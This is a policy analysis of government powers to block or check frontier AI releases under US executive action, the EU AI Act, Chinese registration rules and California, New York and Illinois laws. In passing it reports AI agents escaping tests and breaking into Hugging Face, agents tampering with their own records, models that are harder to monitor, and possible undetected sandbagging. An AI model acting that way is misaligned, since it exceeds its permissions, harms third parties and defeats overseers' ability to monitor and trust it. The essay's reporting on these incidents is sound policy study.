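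OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but its closest rival had lost its two best models in one evening two weeks earlier, which must have made the request more persuasive. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order.

That order does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models, but this restriction applies only to its section on frontier models. A later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so Commerce can still require a licence under export law, as it did ten days after Trump signed the order.

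### What the government could decide by December 2026

Washington added three more arrangements between August and October, but none of them gave officials a new power to block a model.

| Arrangement | What the government can decide | What it can't do under the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its review framework | Whether a model's hacking abilities reach the NSA's threshold | Make a developer take part, or block a release |
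| Export-control letters | Whether a developer needs a licence to give foreign nationals access | Unclear, because no court has ruled on the limits |
| White House accord | Nothing about a particular model | Penalise a company for breaking its promises |
| Super Intelligence Force | What to recommend to the president | Order a test, a delay or a recall |

The review framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still confidential in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and there is no sign that the White House has published it since. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the result of a review, or even say that one took place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI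 had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but the public doesn't know what the reviewers concluded.

The NSA's finding under the order covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The finding also doesn't assess the model's safeguards. It identifies models the government would like to see early and leads to talks with the developer about which trusted partners should get them first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that 30 days may be too short to find the risks and that the review has no effect if a major developer declines to take part.

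The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has a large role in setting the threshold and also decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check for mistakes. It suggests using government-sponsored research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. It also calls for public criteria for trusted partners, since the executive order contains none.

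On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, including any attempts to get into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
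4. An independent committee of the board reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to The National Law Review, it sets no standard for auditors' independence, doesn't require companies to publish the reports, and puts no agency in charge. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. A company could therefore keep all four promises and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that publicly makes these promises and then breaks them. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't affect a developer that never signed.

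Most of the accord had not yet taken effect in early December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to have their board committees meet by then.

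Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). So far the Force is more like a commission of inquiry. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations, and it is considering whether developers should have to report incidents. Its charter also covers standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

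The export-control letter was therefore still the only one of these instruments the government had used to stop a frontier model. According to a second Cato Institute commentary, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force and a senior Pentagon official, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

### The case for a public power to stop a release

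A government has the best claim to act for the people outside the company who would be harmed. Only a government can bind every developer in its territory, including those that have no safety committee and don't want a review by METR. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused a direct request, persuasion had already failed when Lutnick wrote his letter.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Days before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment shows to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic again supported such a power under a law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but said this order met none of those conditions.

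There were reasons to suspect favouritism. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now a member of the Super Intelligence Force, celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models.

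But the evidence is consistent with either fair or vindictive treatment of Anthropic. The administration restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks, so it wasn't worried only about Anthropic. It may have asked OpenAI politely and ordered Anthropic abruptly because Fable 5 was already on sale. On the other hand, there is no public sign that OpenAI received a similar letter after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and harmed that company. Such letters are private, though, so OpenAI may have received one. A published standard would make it easier to tell whether officials acted fairly.

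The Cato Institute worries mainly that a president could withdraw a model to punish a company for its politics, but excessive leniency toward a favoured company may be the bigger danger. In the earlier illustration, society should hold back a model when the probability that it is dangerous is above about 9%. Suppose officials hold back a disliked company's models above 5%, and a favoured company's only above 30%. At a probability of 7%, they wrongly hold back the disliked company's model, for an expected loss of 9.3 instead of 7. At 20%, they wrongly let the favoured company release its model, for an expected loss of 20 instead of 8. The second mistake adds about five times as much expected loss as the first, and nobody with the right to sue has much reason to challenge it.

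The NSA has the same good reasons as AISI to keep its test details secret. But the government could still publish the level of ability that concerns it and give a company its reasons in confidence. In June it did neither. Anthropic publicly described the technique within hours, so withholding the reasons protected very little.

Secrecy also favours large companies, because small developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that some large companies have seen the review framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

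Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. Rules can be slow, and an emergency power has to work faster than normal rulemaking, but Commerce could have acted the same evening under a rule that required it to give Anthropic written reasons within a few days, let an independent body review them, and ended the order automatically if the reasons proved inadequate. Nearly two-thirds of Americans in a CBS News poll already doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and a recall without published reasons gives them little cause to change their minds.

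## The EU AI Act: the developer judges first and the Commission can overrule

Like recent state laws in California, New York and Illinois, the EU AI Act lets a developer decide whether its own model is safe enough to release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to overrule the developer and order the model off the European market, which it exercises through its AI Office. Unlike the US Commerce Department, the Commission has a procedure written for AI models, but there is no public sign that it had done more than ask for information by early December.

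### Which models face the strictest rules

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

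A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results or how many businesses use it. After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

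The Commission therefore controls who must follow the strictest rules. But a model that crosses this line isn't necessarily too dangerous to release. Its developer only has to test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission depends largely on developers to report how much computing power they used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three policy groups urged the EU to develop ways to check these reports.

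### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

Developers judge danger under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that they can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists four risks that signatories must always manage: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, has no threshold for manipulation, so the Code requires a decision about that risk that the framework does not.

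The developer first defines risk tiers for each of the four risks. Each tier must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do, and there must always be at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. According to Pistillo, an early draft of the Code called for developers to use a fixed scale that would be comparable across companies where possible. The final Code sets no common scale, so two developers could place equally capable models in different tiers.

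The Code also requires the developer to explain and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster. A model can reach a high tier and still go on sale if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

The developer then has to add a safety margin in case tests missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves after testing, or users get around its safeguards. Suppose a model reaches a tier when novices using it can complete 60% of a laboratory task, and in tests they complete 52%. A developer that adds 5 points for missed abilities and 5 for later improvement gets 62%, so it must treat the model as having reached the tier. With half the margin, it gets 57% and the model stays below. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so a developer that follows every step still has a lot of influence over whether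 its model reaches a tier.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, but they have no veto. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few groups can do this work, so the second exception could apply quite often.

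If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. If it finds every risk acceptable, it can release the model and send the AI Office a Model Report. The report covers the reasons for going ahead, the safety margin, what would make the reasoning fail, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The Office gets the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, so it sees more than the public does.

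The report is due by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 working days later. For a model released in the EU on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, the full report could have arrived as late as 24 September. The Code sets no waiting period for the Office to read the report and object before release.

### A disputed finding, stage by stage

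Suppose a developer finds that a model falls below the developer's own risk tier for biological weapons and releases it. An employee then tells the AI Office that the testers left out techniques that would have raised the score. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two ways to send the Office such evidence. Insiders can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint.

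A scientific panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It must support an alert with facts and reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

The times below are estimates, since no case has gone through all the stages.

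| Stage | What the Commission needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | A Model Report, complaint, tip-off or panel alert | 2 weeks to 2 months |
| Demand documents (Article 91) | A stated legal basis and purpose | 2 to 4 months |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | 2 to 5 months |
| Require measures (Article 93) | For new safeguards, a "serious and substantiated concern" from the evaluation | 1 to 3 months |
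| Impose a fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | A further year or more |

The Commission can demand documents without first proving a breach. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request has to identify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or incomplete answers. In this case, the Office would want the raw results, a list of the techniques the testers left out, and the reasoning behind the safety margin.

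If the documents weren't enough to decide, the Office could consult a board of member states and either test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The Act allows access through the ordinary interface for software developers or by other technical means, including source code. Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that evaluators also need the weights and the surrounding infrastructure. It cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR could not have detected the model deliberately underperforming. Deeper access would be particularly useful here because the dispute is about whether the tests revealed everything the model could do.

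The Commission could then require more safeguards, restrict sales, or have the developer withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the Act explicitly requires a worrying evaluation only for the demand for more safeguards, while a restriction or withdrawal just has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission might therefore be able to skip the evaluation in an emergency, though a court would probably still expect solid evidence. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the case.

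On these estimates, an order would come about five and a half to 14 months after release, and the developer could keep selling the model until then. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a slow case would probably end with a ruling on a model that its developer had already replaced. The ruling could still affect how the developer tests its next model, but it would do little about the harm the replaced model could cause.

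Fines take longer because the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. Under the Digital Markets Act, another EU technology law, the Commission fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, 13 months after opening its investigations. The developer can also take the Commission to the EU's courts. These protections are much stronger than those Anthropic had against the US order in June.

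The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. If holding back a new model costs a developer a tenth of its daily sales, the maximum fine equals the cost of about 110 days of delay, or 22 days if the developer expects only a one in five chance of paying it. So the fine may deter a developer from skipping a few weeks of testing, but not from releasing a model that would need many months of work. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that orders to stop using a system could hurt companies more than fines.

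### What the Commission has done so far

The developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of getting its new powers, on 29 August according to Mondaq, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

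It's not entirely clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq notes that under separate rules for AI systems, companies can ignore a simple request and risk a fine only if they reply with false information. Every company did reply about safety, according to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Office was still analysing the replies on 9 November, at least ten weeks after requesting them.

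On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Code gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, but this deadline only helps if they notice the breach.

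In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the Commission as investigating the two companies. This was probably not a formal investigation, because Virkkunen still said in November that the Commission could open investigations later.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report that this exemption made enforcement unclear in the case of the Hugging Face attack.

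The argument for covering unreleased models is that the Act also requires developers to assess risks from developing a model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat these duties as beginning with the main training run. That reading seems fair for a model the developer later sells, but it is much harder to apply to a research model the developer never means to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

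Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That may be true where the duties already apply, but the same exemption makes it uncertain. The Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model also concern its availability on the market, so the Commission has no obvious way to use them to stop an internal test.

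### The AI Office's staff

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. In September, The New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40. A recommendation published by artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for 100. In October, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

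The Office has some technical skill. In 2025 it and two other members of an international network of testing institutes ran a joint cybersecurity test of AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It has since appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces an outside group that will help the Office with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

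These facilities could considerably shorten the evaluation stage. Until they are ready, the Office will probably rely on the developers' own evidence, even when it doubts that evidence.

### Hungary's proposal to put EU teams inside developers

Hungary wants the EU to step in earlier. In October it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who would work alongside developers during training and testing. The experts would assess risks and could slow down or stop work on a model they considered dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued on 1 December that developers' voluntary promises are not enough and that governments need to take over such initiatives.

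The paper also called for vetted, security-cleared evaluators and a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The contact points would be inexpensive and could start soon. The power to stop development would be a much bigger change. It would give a public authority access like METR's at Anthropic, plus the right to block development, which METR doesn't have. It would also cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

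The EU would have trouble putting this into practice. METR has six people at Anthropic, and placing that many at each of five developers would take 30 of the evaluation unit's 36 staff. Most of the leading developers are American, and the White House might object, as it did to early access for Britain's testers. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe, but a developer might then release its best models elsewhere first. The EU would probably also have to change the Act, which exempts testing before release.

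### Whose definition of danger does the Commission enforce?

Even a well-staffed team inside a developer would need a standard to judge by. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office enforces definitions it has little power over. The Code tells developers to justify their criteria but lets them decide which justifications are good enough.

She gives the example of OpenAI's tests of Astra's dangerous abilities. When the model refused a task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This cautious approach avoids mistaking unwillingness for inability. It reflects a judgment that underestimating the model's abilities is worse than overestimating them, and another developer could choose differently without breaking the Code.

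Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make value judgments. Developers would explain what they decided at each point and why. The Office would not dictate these decisions, but it could compare them across companies and question any that stood out.

That would make it easier to spot a developer with an unusually small safety margin, but the Office would still not know which margin is too small. If all developers used similar margins, comparing them might make a poor practice look normal. To overrule a developer that had followed its own criteria, the Commission would still have to argue that the criteria were inadequate. The Act allows this because it requires developers to reduce systemic risk, not merely to follow their own policies. But nobody has tested how much evidence a court would require, so a few published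 examples of unacceptable risk would help both the Commission and developers.

### China: a regulator clears the service before launch

In China, the regulator defines the standard and applies it before launch. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China any generative AI service that is open to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company carries out a security assessment and submits the results, and officials can refuse registration. They had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so checking large numbers of AI products before launch is feasible.

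The tests have numerical pass marks. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Two officials with the same results would have little trouble agreeing on whether a service had passed, but they could more easily disagree about whether a model had crossed most developers' capability thresholds.

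The 31 risks mostly concern the content a service gives its users. They include threats to state power and national unity, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The pass marks don't measure whether a model could help someone design a new pathogen or could break out of a test environment. Registration also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

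## California, New York and Illinois: the developer decides and the state checks

Like the EU, California, New York and Illinois let the developer decide whether its model has crossed a danger threshold. Each state can take a developer to court if the developer breaks its own safety framework, but none has given officials the European Commission's power to order a model off the market.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first of the three laws, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but it doesn't require developers to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

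### Rules that each developer writes for itself

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

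The oversight condition may exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal closely directs the model, because the model then has human oversight. A developer can still cover such attacks in its framework, as OpenAI does, but the laws don't clearly require it to.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines its thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use. None of the laws specifies how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold or how good the safeguards must be. The developer can change its thresholds if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

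With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish these on the day of release, so the public may have no time to object beforehand.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes and applies the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer |
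| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
| Can officials require more information? | Only under other laws | Yes, by making new rules | They can request the redacted audit report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can officials block a release as too dangerous? | No | No | No |

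### What officials find out

Developers must report every "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. An incident also counts if it causes the kind of catastrophe the law describes. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

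The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody and probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would most likely have qualified only because of deception. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records, and the evaluation they were in tested hacking rather than deception. That might be enough, but only if the tampering showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

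Large developers also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally, so officials learn something about models that are never sold. In California, a developer can change the schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, but in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change. The public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports through records requests. California's office will publish only anonymised incident totals, starting in January 2027.

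None of the three laws gives officials the right to run their own tests on a model or to demand the raw results. New York comes closest to having a regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and require further reports, and it charges large developers for its costs.

Large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists mainly names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office can ask for more information, but the Act doesn't let it refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement isn't a safety licence. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. Illinois has almost the same rule.

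New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger version in 2025. It banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The final version repealed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The ban would have let a court judge the danger for itself, whatever the developer's framework said, but under the final Act a court can consider only whether the developer followed its framework, filed the required documents and told the truth.

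### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law, including by following their own frameworks. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

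The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can restrict this reading to its own premises and ban copying and note-taking.

The audit report must describe any material departure from the law and the reason for it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. That assessment could be useful at Anthropic, where it's unclear how independent the Responsible Scaling Officer is.

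The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a threshold is sensible or a model is safe. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 60% on a virology test, and the model scores 58%. The developer can release the model without the extra safeguards and pass the audit, even if the 60% threshold was reckless.

A yearly audit will also come too late to affect most releases. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks would put out about five between audits, and a mistake made just after one audit could go unreported for more than a year. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask to see the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too, so the auditor may know more than the officials who would have to act on the findings.

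OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have wanted their rivals to meet the same requirements. The audit is also a smaller change for Anthropic than it might seem, because the company had already promised regular outside reviews of whether it followed its own procedures.

### What California gave up

California nearly required yearly audits as well. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a working group to propose a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

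SB 1047 would have required developers to put safety and security measures in place before they began training a model, be able to shut it down completely, get an outside audit every year, and report incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that fines could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

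Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The objection has some merit, because a developer can't switch off copies of weights it has already published. It doesn't apply to audits, though, and an Assembly committee later put those back into a draft of SB 53. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, but the final law left them out.

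Earlier drafts of SB 53 would also have let the attorney general update the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change those definitions.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Once a state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, someone has to decide what the framework means. This question arose in practice in February 2026, when the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

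OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model was High in cybersecurity and could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't work independently for that long.

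More testing could have shown how long the model could work alone, but not which reading of the framework was right. SB 53 gives critics no way to get an answer on their own. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports but has no stated power to interpret a framework. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so a watchdog, customer or rival would have to persuade the attorney general to sue before a judge could decide what OpenAI's document meant.

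It's hard to predict how a judge would rule. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, which would favour The Midas Project, but they also tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, so OpenAI could probably defend a public claim that it had complied. But that protection doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading of it could still be a violation.

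Winning such a case would have little direct effect. A $1 million fine is about 53 minutes of sales for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. If finishing its safeguards would delay a release by two weeks and lose it $20 million in sales, the developer would save money by breaking its framework, even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity and private lawsuits would probably worry it more than the fine.

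SB 53 also doesn't provide for a court order to halt a release. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce a halt ordered by the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, but can't make the committee order one.

OpenAI can settle the question for future models by rewriting the disputed passage, since the state doesn't have to approve changes to a framework. SB 53 also gives every developer a reason to write its framework loosely, because weaker commitments are harder to break. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause. It gave other, plausible reasons for the change, but the new wording also left the state less to enforce.

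In this dispute, outsiders could compare OpenAI's public documents and spot a possible breach. A violation that appeared only in internal records would probably need a whistleblower. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it might not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, reportedly over information-sharing, although other California laws might have. New York's final Act has no whistleblower protections.

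### California's registered verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system of independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These are outside bodies that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, became law the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

California's Government Operations Agency will run the SB 813 system from January 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says verifiers will need appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. Under an earlier version of the bill, the agency itself would have decided which auditors had shown enough expertise to become verifiers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*.

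That version covered checking whether an AI system complied with state law and assessing it against an "advanced safety standard". If the agency adopts a demanding standard, an assessment could go further than the Illinois audit by examining whether a developer's threshold or safeguards are good enough.

AB 1405 prohibits anyone who hasn't registered from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. MLex reports that it also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. As of March 2026, the bill banned conflicts of interest and had the agency handle reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

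A verifier's finding will probably have little direct legal effect. McNerney's office calls the SB 813 system voluntary, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier or follow its advice. OpenAI would have had to agree to an assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex. If the verifier had then concluded that OpenAI misread its framework, the company could still have kept the model on sale, but the attorney general would have had expert evidence. A favourable finding would have helped OpenAI defend itself.

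The registry may matter more once the Illinois audits begin. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so auditors who visit them there would presumably have to register in California. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and more states to add requirements.

### Is this "trust but verify"?

Supporters describe California's approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor's working group produced. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend the idea in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold much of the technical expertise,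 so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence behind them. Public bodies can then check the developers' claims, and lawmakers can use what everyone has learned to write later laws.

Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped separating safe models from dangerous ones, and a legislature would probably have taken longer than the company to notice and respond. This is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute.

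The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also points out that a company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and that the Act does not require developers to reduce such a risk if they discover it in a model already on sale. ARI preferred New York's approach because it banned unreasonably risky models, but New York has since repealed that ban.

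The text of SB 53 supports ARI on verification. Officials review what developers send them and can sue, but the Act gives them no right to inspect anything. The attorney general's ordinary investigative powers may fill part of this gap once there is reason to suspect a violation. The California report, in a passage ARI quotes, called transparency "insufficient" and independent verification necessary. It gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies that distorted public understanding of the evidence.

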